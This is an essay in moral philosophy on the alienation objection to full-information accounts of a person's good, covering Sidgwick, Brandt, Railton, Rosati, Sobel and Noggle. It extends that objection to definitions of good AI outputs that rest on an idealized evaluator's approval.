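# The alienation objection to full-information accounts of the good, applied to idealized evaluators of AI

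## What is a fully informed self, and what is an idealized evaluator of AI outputs?

According to full-information accounts of the good in moral philosophy, what is good for a person is what that person would want, or would want themselves to want, if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. These are theories of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it, rather than of right and wrong. Critics have long raised the alienation objection, which is that full information might change people so much that the informed version's wishes lose their connection to what the actual person cares about now. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) is a recent contribution to this continuing dispute.

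Some definitions of well-behaved AI resemble full-information accounts of the good. Under these definitions, an AI system's output is good if an idealized evaluator would approve of it. An idealized evaluator is a hypothetical judge with more information, time or rationality than any real judge has. If the alienation objection works against full-information accounts, it may also work against these definitions.

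### From actual desires to informed desires

A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, opens with a person who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. This case is enough to refute the simplest desire theory, on which something is good for a person if and only if the person desires it. Ignorance can also leave a desire missing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would still benefit that person.

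Some desire theorists think the simple theory can handle cases like the bleach. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) considers someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. He suggests that eating the pie is good in itself for this person but bad all things considered, because the resulting sickness will frustrate many other desires they already have. Drinking bleach would frustrate nearly all of them. Heathwood counts it an advantage that nobody has to guess what a better-informed person would want. The reply works well for poisons and allergies, but less obviously for the pineapple, where the problem is a desire that does not yet exist. It is also a minority position, and Heathwood reports that the standard response is to correct the desires.

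That response goes back at least to the nineteenth century. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that what a person desires is only that person's "apparent good". He saw that knowing the facts is not enough to correct a mistaken desire. Someone may drink champagne knowing that it will disagree with him, because he foresees the bad effects without feeling them in advance. So Sidgwick required a person to foresee consequences emotionally as well as intellectually. He also saw a problem with defining the good by the absence of later regret. Some conduct changes what people want, so a man might live out his days as "a contented pig", regretting nothing, when he could have been something better.

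Sidgwick's final formula therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. The judge is the person before any of those courses has reshaped his desires. The formula appealed to Sidgwick partly because it explains "good" entirely through facts, actual or hypothetical, and needs no separate judgement of value. But he found it somewhat paradoxical to claim that people ordinarily mean anything so elaborate, and he preferred a reading on which the desire for one's own good carries a dictate of reason.

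In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls moved from single desires to whole lives. Heathwood quotes his formula that a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for that person. The person finds this plan by carefully reviewing what carrying out each plan would be like, in light of all the relevant facts, and choosing the one that would best realize his more fundamental desires.

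Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), went further than either in describing an idealization procedure, the steps that turn an actual person into an idealized one. He called it cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that the person confronts a desire with the relevant information by bringing that information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time. Brandt allowed no appeal to anyone's prestige, no evaluative language, no reward or punishment and no artificially induced feelings, since any of these could bring in outside values. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and as irrational if it could not survive.

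Sennett objects that the test counts a craving as rational if exposure to the facts leaves it in place. A compulsive eater may know every danger and still crave food, and an alcoholic may have lost family, job and friends and still want to drink. Brandt accepted this result for desires that people learn so firmly in early life that nothing extinguishes them. Sennett thinks this concession is a serious mistake. It does show that the procedure measures whether facts *would* change a particular person's desire, and Brandt supplies no further standard for whether they should.

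Accounts differ on how much the informed person must know. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt required only established facts, while Sidgwick and later Peter Railton required perfect or full information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirements grow. Knowing about what one desires may not be enough without knowing the alternatives. The person must also be able to understand the information. Even then, choosing between two films takes some acquaintance with how each would affect oneself, which may require having seen them. If the person must also be instrumentally rational, meaning competent at fitting means to ends, the result is someone who has experienced every life open to the actual person and draws no faulty conclusions from any of it.

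Sobel's reason for going to such lengths is that a desire has a better claim to authority when it responds to what the option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the tester cleanses the palate between flavours and varies their order, but doesn't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win.

### Why the informed self should advise

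Full information creates its own difficulty, because it changes what a person needs. In crazy88's second case, someone wants to go to the cinema but does not know when the films start. Looking up the times would be good for this person, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If a person's good is whatever their fully informed self wants, then looking up the times does this person no good, which is absurd.

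Shope (1978) named the general mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, and found it across the theory of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good". Someone commits the conditional fallacy when they explain a fact by what would happen if a certain condition held, but overlook that the condition would change that fact. Here the fact is that the film-goer has a use for information, and the condition is that the film-goer has all of it.

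Idealization can create wants as well as remove them. Heathwood takes an example from James Griffin, who remarked that giving him caviar now would do him no favour unless it was part of training his palate. A fully informed Griffin, who knew the taste firsthand, might want caviar very much, even though the actual Griffin would get nothing out of it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, includes the repair in his definition of a person's good. He starts with an actual individual, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his own body, mind, capacities, circumstances and history and about the laws of nature that bear on them. This idealized version of A, called A+, also has flawless instrumental rationality. Railton then asks A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.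 X is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest of A's that the answer identifies. What A+ wants for himself does not determine A's good. In less technical terms, Railton says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

Railton explains the detour in a footnote, where he writes that A+ and A may have quite different interests because of the changes idealization involves. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, because there is none left to have, but he might still want to want more knowledge if he were put back in A's place. This handles the film times case. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the formula as designed to avoid that fallacy. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* attributes the same thought about reasons for action to Sobel. On its account,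 he looks to what A+ would advise A to do because some of A's reasons exist only when A is not ideal, and a theorist who looked elsewhere could miss them.

An informed self can thus serve as an example or as an advisor. As an example, the informed self has wants of their own, and the actual person's good is to have those wants satisfied. As an advisor, the informed self wants things on the actual person's behalf, given that person's situation. An informed self who knows the session times and loves caviar is a poor example for someone who knows neither. An advisor would tell the film-goer to check the listings and would not want Griffin to be served caviar. Shemmer calls Railton's version the "advice model". Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, applied the name "Ideal Advisor" to the views of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton. But as Murphy observes, only Railton of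 these four appeals to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, so strictly only his informed self gives advice.

Railton illustrates the formula with Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. If he imagined himself in Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear liquids.

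Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and his surroundings. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus's wants therefore indicate what is good for Lonnie, but they don't make it good for him.

In Lonnie's case, as with the bleach, the informed verdict differs from the original only because a true belief has replaced a false or missing one. Lonnie wanted to settle his stomach all along. This kind of change is belief correction. In value change, by contrast, the verdict shifts because the judge cares about different things, or cares more or less about the same things. Railton's formula does not confine A+ to belief correction. Railton remarked that beliefs and desires seem to vary together, so that people who come to share more beliefs tend to share more desires. He also allowed that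 A+ might find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own present desires when imagining himself as A. He treated this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. He thought it called for caution and a "perturbation theory", but was not sufficient grounds for scepticism about people's interests.

### From a person's good to a good output

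To align an AI system is, loosely, to make it act as the people it serves would have it act. One way to make that precise is to look at what the system produces and ask whether somebody approves. An output-based definition of alignment then rests on a formula with two blanks:

> An output is good if evaluator E would approve of it under conditions C.

The simplest way to fill the blanks is to let E be the user and C be ordinary life. Suppose that Lonnie asks an AI assistant what to drink. One answer recommends milk, and he rates it highly. Another recommends clear fluids and warns him that he will not enjoy them, and he rates it poorly. He ranks the worse answer higher because he does not know that he is dehydrated, which is also why his craving misled him. Reading the two answers more carefully would not necessarily help him.

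Giving the evaluator the missing facts seems like the obvious remedy, and a commenter under crazy88's post describes how this might work. An AI with an accurate model of a person will correctly predict that the person is going to drink the bleach, but intuitively it should hand over water. If the designers can separate, within the model, what the person ultimately values from what the person believes about the world, they can replace those beliefs with the AI's better ones and run the model of the person's decision again. The result is a preference for water. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more who they wished to be, builds on the same idea of correcting beliefs.

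The commenter gives a further reason why the approach appeals to engineers. A chess programmer who is told that a good move is a wise and highly informed one learns nothing that could go into a program. "Add true information and run the decision again" at least sounds like a procedure that someone could approximate. The commenter grants that this would be hard, because an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and may not separate neatly into values and beliefs.

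Condition C can also mean very different things. In the related debate about reasons for action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists full information, cognitive psychotherapy, vivid awareness of everything relevant, faultless deliberation from one's existing motivations, practical rationality and ideal virtue. Deliberation from existing motivations starts from what the actual person already cares about, whereas making E ideally virtuous may require giving E new concerns from the outset.

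With the blanks filled by an idealized evaluator, the formula lines up with Railton's almost clause by clause.

| | A person's good | A good AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X | An output is good if E would approve of it under C |
| Thing under judgement | Something A might want or seek | Something the AI might produce |
| Judge | A+, an idealized version of A | E, who may or may not be a version of the actual person |
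| Idealization | Full and vivid information, no errors of reasoning | Whatever C adds: information, time, rationality |
| Person whose interests count | A, as A actually is | The actual person, for whom the AI acts |

The match is imperfect in the third row because A+ is by definition a version of A, while E might be the user, a hired rater or a committee. The formula for AI also doesn't specify whether E is an example or an advisor, and the conditional fallacy returns if a designer chooses the wrong one. For example, an evaluator who already knows when every film starts has no use for an assistant's answer about a start time. E can approve of the answer only by judging it as an answer for the actual person.

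Some people who use the AI formula may not intend it as a definition. Crazy88's post distinguishes theories of the good from CEV for a single person on this basis. A definition of what is good for someone has to give a plausible answer in every case, so one clear counterexample seriously damages it. If idealization is instead offered as a method for finding out what is good for people, it only has to be reasonably accurate, and we can weigh its errors against those of other methods.

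Loeb (1995) thinks philosophers should ultimately reject full-information theories, but attributes the theories' resilience to two powerful intuitions, one epistemological and one motivational. The case for idealizing an evaluator draws mostly on the epistemological intuition that people judge better when they know more. The motivational intuition is close to the alienation constraint, which requires that a person's good be able to engage that person or, as Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of Rosati, connect with what the person cares about. Does an idealized evaluator's approval still reflect what the actual person cares about, or can idealization change the evaluator so much that it no longer does? If it can, which restrictions on the idealization procedure would prevent this?

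## Why might a fully informed self no longer speak for the actual person?

### The alienation constraint

The idea that a person's good must be able to engage that person comes from Railton, one of the main defenders of full-information accounts. In "Facts and Values", he examined the argument from internalism, which had helped persuade philosophers to separate facts from values. It starts from the idea that values have a built-in connection with motivation. Railton set aside moral and aesthetic value and accepted a version of this idea for an individual's good. He wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if the person were rational and aware. He thought that a view without this connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

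Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, explains why the constraint is appealing. A theory of well-being measures how valuable a life is for the person living it, so its standards should not be completely alien to that person's own ends and goals. A theory that simply lists the ingredients of a good life can violate this constraint, because someone might have everything on the list and care about none of it. A theory based on desires seems safer, since getting what we want matters to us.

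"Alienation" has another meaning in moral philosophy, which also owes a lot to Railton. Samuel's *An Individual Reality, Separate from Oneself* recounts that Railton used the word in 1984 for an estrangement between people's affections and their rational, deliberating selves. Someone who sees a spouse mainly as an opportunity to fulfil general duties is alienated in this sense. The alienation constraint instead concerns a gap between a person and the standard by which a theory judges that person's life, which can exist even if the person has no inner conflict.

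Railton thought that full-information accounts satisfied the constraint that a person's good must be something they would find attractive if they were "rational and aware", and that the constraint therefore supported them. These accounts define a person's good as what an informed version of that person would want for them, so some version of the person is guaranteed to find it attractive. But if "rational and aware" means having everything Railton gives A+, the fully informed version of A, the account passes by definition whatever A's own reaction, because A+ can hardly fail to be attracted to what he himself wants for A. A might find the recommended life repellent for as long as he lives, even when calm and well informed. Critics therefore applied the constraint to someone much closer to A and used it against the accounts Railton meant it to support.

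Rosati applied it to the person under what she called "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin summarizes as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A man in the first week of grief may care about nothing, but because he is in distress, this doesn't show that nothing is good for him. Similarly, Lonnie's lack of interest in clear liquids doesn't show that they aren't good for him if a nearby doctor could tell him that he is dehydrated. Ordinary optimal conditions correct for grief and ignorance but leave people with roughly the emotional capacities they already have.

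Rosati's 1996 article "Internalism and the Good for a Person" developed this into a position she called two-tier internalism. Something can be good for a person only if she would care about it, on her actual self's behalf, under some suitable conditions C. This is close to Railton's view, but Rosati added a restriction on C. It must matter to the person, under ordinary optimal conditions, what she would care about under C. Lonnie, resting calmly in his hotel room, would presumably care what he would want if he knew what was wrong with his body, so that knowledge is a suitable condition. He would have no similar interest in what he would want after a month of hypnosis. Rosati's version thus allows idealization, provided that the idealized standpoint matters to the person before she is idealized.

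### The blunt person and her empathetic advisor

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, had already argued that full-information accounts violate the constraint. Her first argument grants, for the time being, that a fully informed self is possible. We can reconstruct it like this:

1. Something can be good for a person only if she could care about it under ordinary optimal conditions.
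2. On a full-information account, a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her.
3. To be fully informed, that self must grasp what each option is like, in imagination as well as in intellect. Grasping some options takes emotional capacities that the actual person lacks.
4. Acquiring those capacities changes what one cares about.
5. So the fully informed self may want things for the actual person that the actual person does not care about.
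6. The actual person need not care what this changed self wants and, without the new capacities, may be unable to.
7. So a full-information account can imply that something is good for a person even though she could not care about it under ordinary optimal conditions, which contradicts premise 1.

Norlin reports the case of someone who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her informed self has to grasp the discomfort this causes, which takes empathy with the friends. The actual person has no empathy, so if her informed self wishes that she would keep quiet, she may be indifferent to that wish.

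If the blunt person enjoys company and hasn't noticed that her friends are starting to avoid her, the advice corrects a belief, and she has the same sort of reason to take it that Lonnie has to drink clear liquids. For the example to help Rosati, the blunt person must already know all such facts. She knows that her remarks sting and that her friends will put up with them, and she likes saying what she thinks. Her informed self differs only in that she also feels what her friends feel. The advice then comes from a change in values, and no further facts that the blunt person could take in as she is would lead her to the same conclusion.

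Understanding someone's pain does not always involve sympathy, which gives a reason to doubt premise 3. A skilled bully knows exactly which remark will hurt. If the informed self understood her friends in the same way, she could have all the information and stay as blunt as ever. But this objection treats purely intellectual knowledge as enough, which is unattractive because Sidgwick's champagne drinker knows the effects and drinks anyway. Theorists required felt foresight to correct people like him, and felt foresight also gives the blunt person's advisor her sympathy.

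One compromise would require felt foresight only of the person's own future experiences, not other people's. This would keep the blunt person's advisor blunt when the options are speaking up and staying quiet, but it would not help when one option is a life in which the person becomes empathetic. The advisor would then have to foresee feelings that are the person's own, and would need empathy to do so.

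Premise 4 is easier to accept for choices about whole lives than for small ones. Rosati opens her article with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business, and points out that whichever we choose, we will come to value some of its activities and experiences. Someone who knows a religious life from the inside knows what it is to love parts of it. Perhaps the advisor could acquire that love in order to understand the life, then put it aside before giving advice. Railton regarded any failure to do this as an error to correct for. If Rosati is right, the information itself causes the error, so anyone correcting for it needs to know which of the advisor's new concerns to discount.

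She compares the blunt person with someone who hates chocolate, who need not order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. This example alone doesn't much threaten Railton. A sensible advisor, however fond of chocolate, would see that the actual person will dislike the pie and would tell her to order something else, just as Griffin's advisor would not serve him caviar. The blunt person's case is harder because her advisor has come to think that the friends' discomfort matters and wants her to act accordingly. This advice doesn't depend on predicting what the blunt person will enjoy, so the advisor would still give it knowing that she feels differently.

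The chocolate comparison also has a weakness for Rosati, because the advisor acquires empathy in order to grasp a fact about the world she would otherwise miss, whereas nobody becomes obsessed with chocolate in order to understand something. A defender of the full-information account could say that it would be odd to ignore the advisor for having gained an insight. Norlin leaves open whether the comparison is a good one, since he thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. But Rosati is attacking a theory about everybody's good, so she needs only a few people who are calm, well informed and still indifferent.

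Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows everything about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept the result if "full information" meant only what the person is capable of knowing.

### Why not stop adding information sooner?

If too much information changes the advisor, full-information theorists could require less, but Loeb's (1995) *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* helps explain why this is difficult. Loeb believes that no single theory can accommodate both the motivational intuition, that people's good is tied to what they are or could be motivated to pursue, and the epistemological intuition, that people's motivations improve as they learn more.

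His opening examples show why the two seem to belong together. In one, a drink is poisoned, much like the glass of bleach. In another, someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In a third, a philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard finds the idea less appealing on hearing that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case information seems to improve the person's desires, but nobody comes to care about anything new. The thirst, the wish to see the accused punished and the interest in money were there from the beginning. Because the information in these examples only corrects beliefs, they give little support to the idea that information improves motivation when it works by changing what someone cares about.

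Noggle constructs a longer series that starts with cases like these. The first involve false beliefs, and the next involve missing information. Dave, for example, is lonely but has never considered that a cat might make a wonderful companion. Noggle himself might believe his more cultured friends when they tell him that opera would enrich his life, yet feel no desire to go until he has heard some. Other tastes take training to acquire. In later cases, a person's character prevents the enjoyment, as when someone is too shy to enjoy being a stand-up comedian or too impatient to appreciate being a parent. The series ends with conversions and changes of ideology that would alter how a person experiences almost everything.

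At each step in the series the person seems to be missing out on something good, so it seems arbitrary to refuse to go further. Yet the link to the actual person has become much weaker. Dave already wants his loneliness to end, and the cat is a means to that. The shy man may have no wish that performing on stage would satisfy. He would enjoy it if he were a different sort of man, but many people could say the same of many things they are content to do without. By the end, Noggle writes, the theory has severed the connection between people and their well-being that was one of its main attractions.

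Noggle also identifies a problem with specifying which character traits an advisor should have. He might be drawn to a life of asceticism and meditation if he became more spiritual, or want to leave philosophy and get an MBA if he became more worldly. Truth is a neutral standard for correct beliefs, but we cannot identify the correct character traits without already knowing what enriches a life, which is what a theory of well-being should explain. To avoid choosing, the theorist must let the advisor consider every option from the point of view of every character and ideology that the person could come to have. Noggle credits Rosati with showing that the reasons for requiring full information lead theorists to this extreme.

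He suspects that the extreme looks acceptable because of a mistaken analogy with knowledge, which suggests that if there are ideal conditions for believing, there must also be ideal conditions for desiring. A theory of ideal belief can remove everything peculiar to my point of view and lose nothing, because what is true for you is true for me. But what makes you well off may not make me well off, so removing whatever is peculiar to my point of view may also remove what made the resulting wishes relevant to *my* well-being. This is a good reason not to extend the intuition about beliefs automatically to what we care about.

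Noggle considers the reply that critics take the advisor too literally. On this view, the advisor is just a vivid way of combining the preferences a person would have if informed in various ways, so no strange being has to exist. He answers that those preferences still belong to imaginary people quite different from the actual person. Character, education, experience and ideology are a large part of who people are and what they care about, and someone with all of these changed is just as foreign to the actual person when the changes are only hypothetical.

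### Personal ideals

Rosati has another reason for doubting that people should defer to their informed selves, which Beaulieu (1997) takes to concern what kind of person to be in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written largely in reply to her. Rosati says that a full-information account identifies people with their current motivational systems. But people also have ideals for themselves, and these can conflict with their current motivations. For example, a quick-tempered man may want to be patient. If he were given full information, the resulting advisor might be very knowledgeable but still quick-tempered. The man can reasonably wonder why he should take instructions from an advisor who still has the trait he is trying to lose.

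Beaulieu replies that ideals belong to a person's motivational system too. The quick-tempered man's wish to be patient is one of his motivations, so the advisor will start out with it. This seems correct, and it shows that full-information accounts needn't ignore ideals, but not that they give ideals the right role. Even if the man's wish to be patient is weaker than his temper on almost any given day, he still judges his temper by it. If the advisor simply ends up with whichever motivations are strongest after full information, the temper may outweigh the ideal, and the man could regard the outcome as a defeat for himself rather than as advice.

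Beaulieu answers that the changes full information would bring to the rest of a person's motivations are beneficial, and he concludes that Rosati has not undermined the authority of fully informed judgements. But it is difficult to say what makes a change beneficial. The advisor's approval can't settle it, because someone who has acquired new values will usually approve of having them. If "beneficial" means good for the actual person, the reply relies on an independent idea of that person's good, which is what full-information theorists set out to define.

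Beaulieu might do better to appeal to the actual person's present view of the change. The quick-tempered man, asked when calm, would probably welcome becoming someone who keeps his temper. This appeal doesn't rely on the advisor's new values, and it fits well with Rosati's two-tier test. But it is much weaker than a general claim that the changes are beneficial, since people would welcome some of the changes that full information brings and reject others. The blunt person, for example, might have no interest in becoming empathetic.

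### Better off dead

An advisor's standards can also rise so far that ordinary life looks worthless. Sobel raises this as the last of four objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The others, including one about an advisor who lives one life after another with amnesia in between, mostly concern whether anyone could become fully informed, but here he grants that someone could. As crazy88 explains it, an idealized self who has experienced something close to perfection might decide that the actual person is so limited that they would be better off dead.

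A fully informed advisor may look at an ordinary human life as we might look at our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be unable to judge such a life objectively because we would keep comparing it with the life before the accident. It could contain plenty of pleasure and affection and still strike us as unbearable. The advisor's verdict of "better off dead" would then reflect how far the life falls short of the advisor's own, when the actual person's good depends on the life's absolute level. Sobel's complaint is that experience of a much better existence could bias the advisor against every lesser one, not simply that the advisor might recommend death, which may sometimes be the best thing for someone.

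Railton's advisor model makes the problem worse, even though A+ advises on A's behalf. A+ has to imagine himself in A's place, losing almost everything he knows and most of his ability to think. His position is very close to that of a healthy person imagining life with brain damage. Someone who looked at A's life from outside, with no thought of having to live it, might judge it more generously.

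A defender can reply that the advisor has discovered how poor ordinary lives are. Noggle connects full-information accounts with John Stuart Mill's idea that only someone who has known both the pleasures of a pig and the pleasures of Socrates can say which are better. Perhaps we should likewise trust an advisor who has known both kinds of life. But knowing which of two lives is better doesn't settle whether the worse one is worth living. Suppose two advisors know exactly the same facts about A's days, but one has just come from a much richer life and the other from a much harder one. If the first wants A's life to end and the second wants it to continue, they can't be disagreeing about any fact of A's life. They care to different degrees about what it contains, which makes this a change in values rather than a correction of beliefs.

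No one knows how a fully informed being would feel about us, so the objection rests on a possibility, but that possibility is enough to raise a problem for a definition of a person's good. Crazy88 thinks the criticism applies equally to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a single person, because the extrapolated volition might be for that person to be killed.

### Wanting something else, being unmoved and lacking authority

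Discussions of alienation often run together three claims about advisors and the people they advise:

- **Different wants:** the advisor wants something for the actual person that this person does not want.
- **Indifference:** the actual person is unmoved on learning what the advisor wants.
- **No authority:** the advisor's wanting something for the actual person does not make it part of that person's good.

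These can differ, as the cases below show. The last is a variation on Rosati's chocolate example, in which the chocolate-hater is so in awe of her chocolate-obsessed self that she orders the pie and then cannot eat it.

| Case | Different wants? | Indifference? | No authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonnie, on hearing that he is dehydrated | Yes | No | The advice has authority |
| A grieving man, on hearing that he should eat | Yes | Yes, for now | The advice has authority |
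| The blunt person, on hearing that she should hold her tongue | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The awestruck chocolate-hater, on hearing that she should order the pie | Yes | No | The advice lacks authority |

The fact that a fully informed self wants different things doesn't show that the actual person would be indifferent to its advice unless we add two premises. The first is that the advice serves nothing the person already cares about. Lonnie, for example, has his own reason to be interested in the advice to drink clear liquids, because they will settle his stomach. The second is that the person has no general wish to do as a better-informed self would want. Norlin's empirical question matters here, because many people seem to have some wish of this kind, at least for medicine and money, and someone who had it without limit would be moved by any such advice.

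A person's indifference to her fully informed self's advice shows that the advice lacks authority only if the alienation constraint holds and the indifference would last under ordinary optimal conditions. The grieving man's indifference would not last. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who imagines learning that an ideal observer's evaluation differs from his own and replying, "without showing any contempt for reason or value, 'So what?'" The same reply from the grieving man would have less force because his distress would explain it, whereas Johnston can give his while thinking clearly. A philosopher who rejects the constraint can accept all this and still insist that keeping quiet would be good for the blunt person, even if she could never care.

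The awestruck chocolate-hater shows that advice can move a person without having authority for her. Her advisor moves her through admiration, and the pie satisfies nothing else she cares about. Explaining what is wrong with the advice requires something like Noggle's claim that well-being is individual, so that an advisor speaks for a person only if guided by what that person cares about. With this premise, one can argue that an advisor lacks authority whenever its wants differ from the person's because of a change in values, without first finding out whether the person would be impressed.

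People can follow their doctors' advice without sharing their doctors' values, because a doctor keeps track of facts about a patient's health that don't depend on what the doctor wants. A passage reproduced in the forum post *Against Utilitarianism* explains why most full-information theorists cannot say this about idealized advisors. They think the advisor's response constitutes the truth about what people have reason to do, rather than tracking an independent truth. On their view, if the advisor's wants change, the person's good changes too, even if nothing about the actual person is different.

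The objection has less force against Railton, because he treats Lonnie-Plus's wants only as an indication of what is good for Lonnie. But he still identifies which of the countless facts about a person make up that person's good by looking at which ones explain what their fully informed self would want. For Lonnie, these are facts about dehydration and an upset stomach, which he already cares about. For the blunt person, they would include her friends' discomfort, but only because becoming fully informed had given her idealized self empathy.

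## Can one mind be fully informed about very different lives?

The case of the blunt person and her advisor assumes that someone could become fully informed. Sobel and Rosati both question this, and Shemmer summarizes their argument. A fully informed person must know how events would feel within every sort of life open to them. To choose between those lives, they must compare the experiences, which requires occupying conflicting points of view at the same time. But nobody can experience an event from two conflicting points of view at once, so nobody can be fully informed. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's formula as it stands, although he believes one reading of the formula escapes it. He warns that the original arguments are more detailed than his summary. Those details matter because different versions of the argument damage a full-information account in different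 ways.

### What facts about a life leave out

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to enter a convent or take over her family's hotel. She can find out when the bell rings in the morning, how many sisters leave within five years and how satisfied the others say they are. But she can't learn from these facts what it is like to pray before dawn in the belief that someone is listening. Philosophers often illustrate this gap with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour without ever leaving a black-and-white room. Most people think Mary learns something when she first sees red. Philosophers disagree about whether she gains a new fact or only a new ability, such as imagining red, but either way she was missing something that could matter if she had to choose between a red room and a blue one.

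Full-information theorists have their own reason to care about the gap. If information is added to show people what an option would be like, as Sobel holds, it would be odd to stop at statistics and testimony. Testimony works well when the listener has had similar experiences. If someone tells Ruth that working at the hotel is like her last job with longer hours, she knows what to expect. But when a nun tells her that convent life is serene, she has to imagine that serenity from her quiet Sundays at home.

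Sobel's argument, as crazy88 presents it, starts from the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Neither claim covers every life, but a full-information account has to rank all the lives open to someone, so a few lives that fit these claims are enough to create a problem for the account.

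Railton might reply that A+, his fully informed version of a person, has unlimited powers of imagination and never needs to live a life to know what it is like. But imagination probably raises the same problem. To imagine convent life perfectly, Ruth's advisor must imagine having a nun's faith and her ignorance of other ways of living. Imagining a life that completely differs little from living it, and could change the advisor just as much.

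### Living the lives one after another

The simplest way to give an advisor experience of many lives is to have her live each one in turn and remember them all. In this serial model, her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor on her fortieth life remembers dozens of kisses, so she doesn't feel what a teenager with nothing to compare it to would feel. She learns what a kiss at fifteen is like for someone who remembers thirty-nine earlier lives, which doesn't help an actual person who will never have those memories.

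Losses change in the same way. If Ruth's mother dies in every life open to Ruth, the advisor will be unprepared for the death only the first time. Many ordinary lives also depend on what the people living them have never seen. A man who has always lived in one valley may be content there partly because he has never imagined living elsewhere. An advisor who has already been a surgeon in a large city might find the valley confining or a relief, but either way she learns how it seems to a former surgeon rather than how it seems to him.

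The first life in the series is therefore the only one the advisor experiences as the actual person would. Murphy quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He likens it to a complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, which is based on the principles people would choose in a hypothetical situation. Critics such as Michael Sandel thought the choosers were too "unencumbered" by the particular contexts that make decisions possible.

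### Forgetting each life, then remembering them all

Sobel considers a more plausible model in which the advisor forgets each life before starting the next. It works like this:

1. The advisor lives one of the possible lives from the inside, with no memory of any other.
2. She then undergoes an amnesia procedure that wipes out her memory of it.
3. She repeats both steps until she has lived every life.
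4. She recovers all the memories.
5. She compares the lives and advises the actual person.

Without memories of the other lives, the advisor can experience each first kiss as a first and can be content as the man in the valley. Sobel's main objection concerns the fourth step, when the memories come back. The advisor then sees each life from a standpoint that nobody had while living it. The valley was the man's whole world, but the advisor now sees it as one place among thousands. Suddenly recalling a life from this new standpoint may be so unlike living it that the advisor can't evaluate it properly.

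This could go wrong in two ways. The advisor's memory might distort the experience, much as people forget how badly something hurt. A theorist could fix this by giving her a perfect memory. But the advisor might also remember the experience exactly and judge it by a new standard. A woman who finds her teenage diary may recall precisely how much a band meant to her at fifteen and be embarrassed by it. Better recall wouldn't restore her earlier verdict, because she cares about different things now.

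Most full-information theorists have to explain why the advisor's standpoint is the right one, because they hold that what is good for a person depends on what the advisor would approve of. They can't avoid this by replying that every judge has some standpoint. A historian can assess a medieval king's reign without sharing the king's outlook, and may see it more clearly for that reason, but the historian, like a doctor, is judging something that doesn't depend on his approval.

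Sobel also suggests that the amnesia process might drive the advisor insane. One could require a sane advisor, but Crazy88 points out that this might leave no candidates, because anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for that person's good might go mad. This seems to be the weaker of Sobel's two objections to the model. No one has evidence about how a mind would respond to thousands of recovered lifetimes, and a theorist is free to imagine a sturdier one. But the sturdier the advisor is, the less the advisor resembles Ruth, which worsens the earlier worry about advisors who no longer speak for the actual person.

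### A character that could prefer one life to the other

Amnesia keeps the advisor's memories of other lives from affecting her experience of the one she is living. Rosati's second argument, as Norlin reports it, concerns the advisor's own character. Rosati contrasts choosing between two lives with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. A person can eat licorice ice cream with the tastes she already has, but choosing between a sympathetic life and an obtuse one determines which sensibilities she will develop and which will wither. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person.

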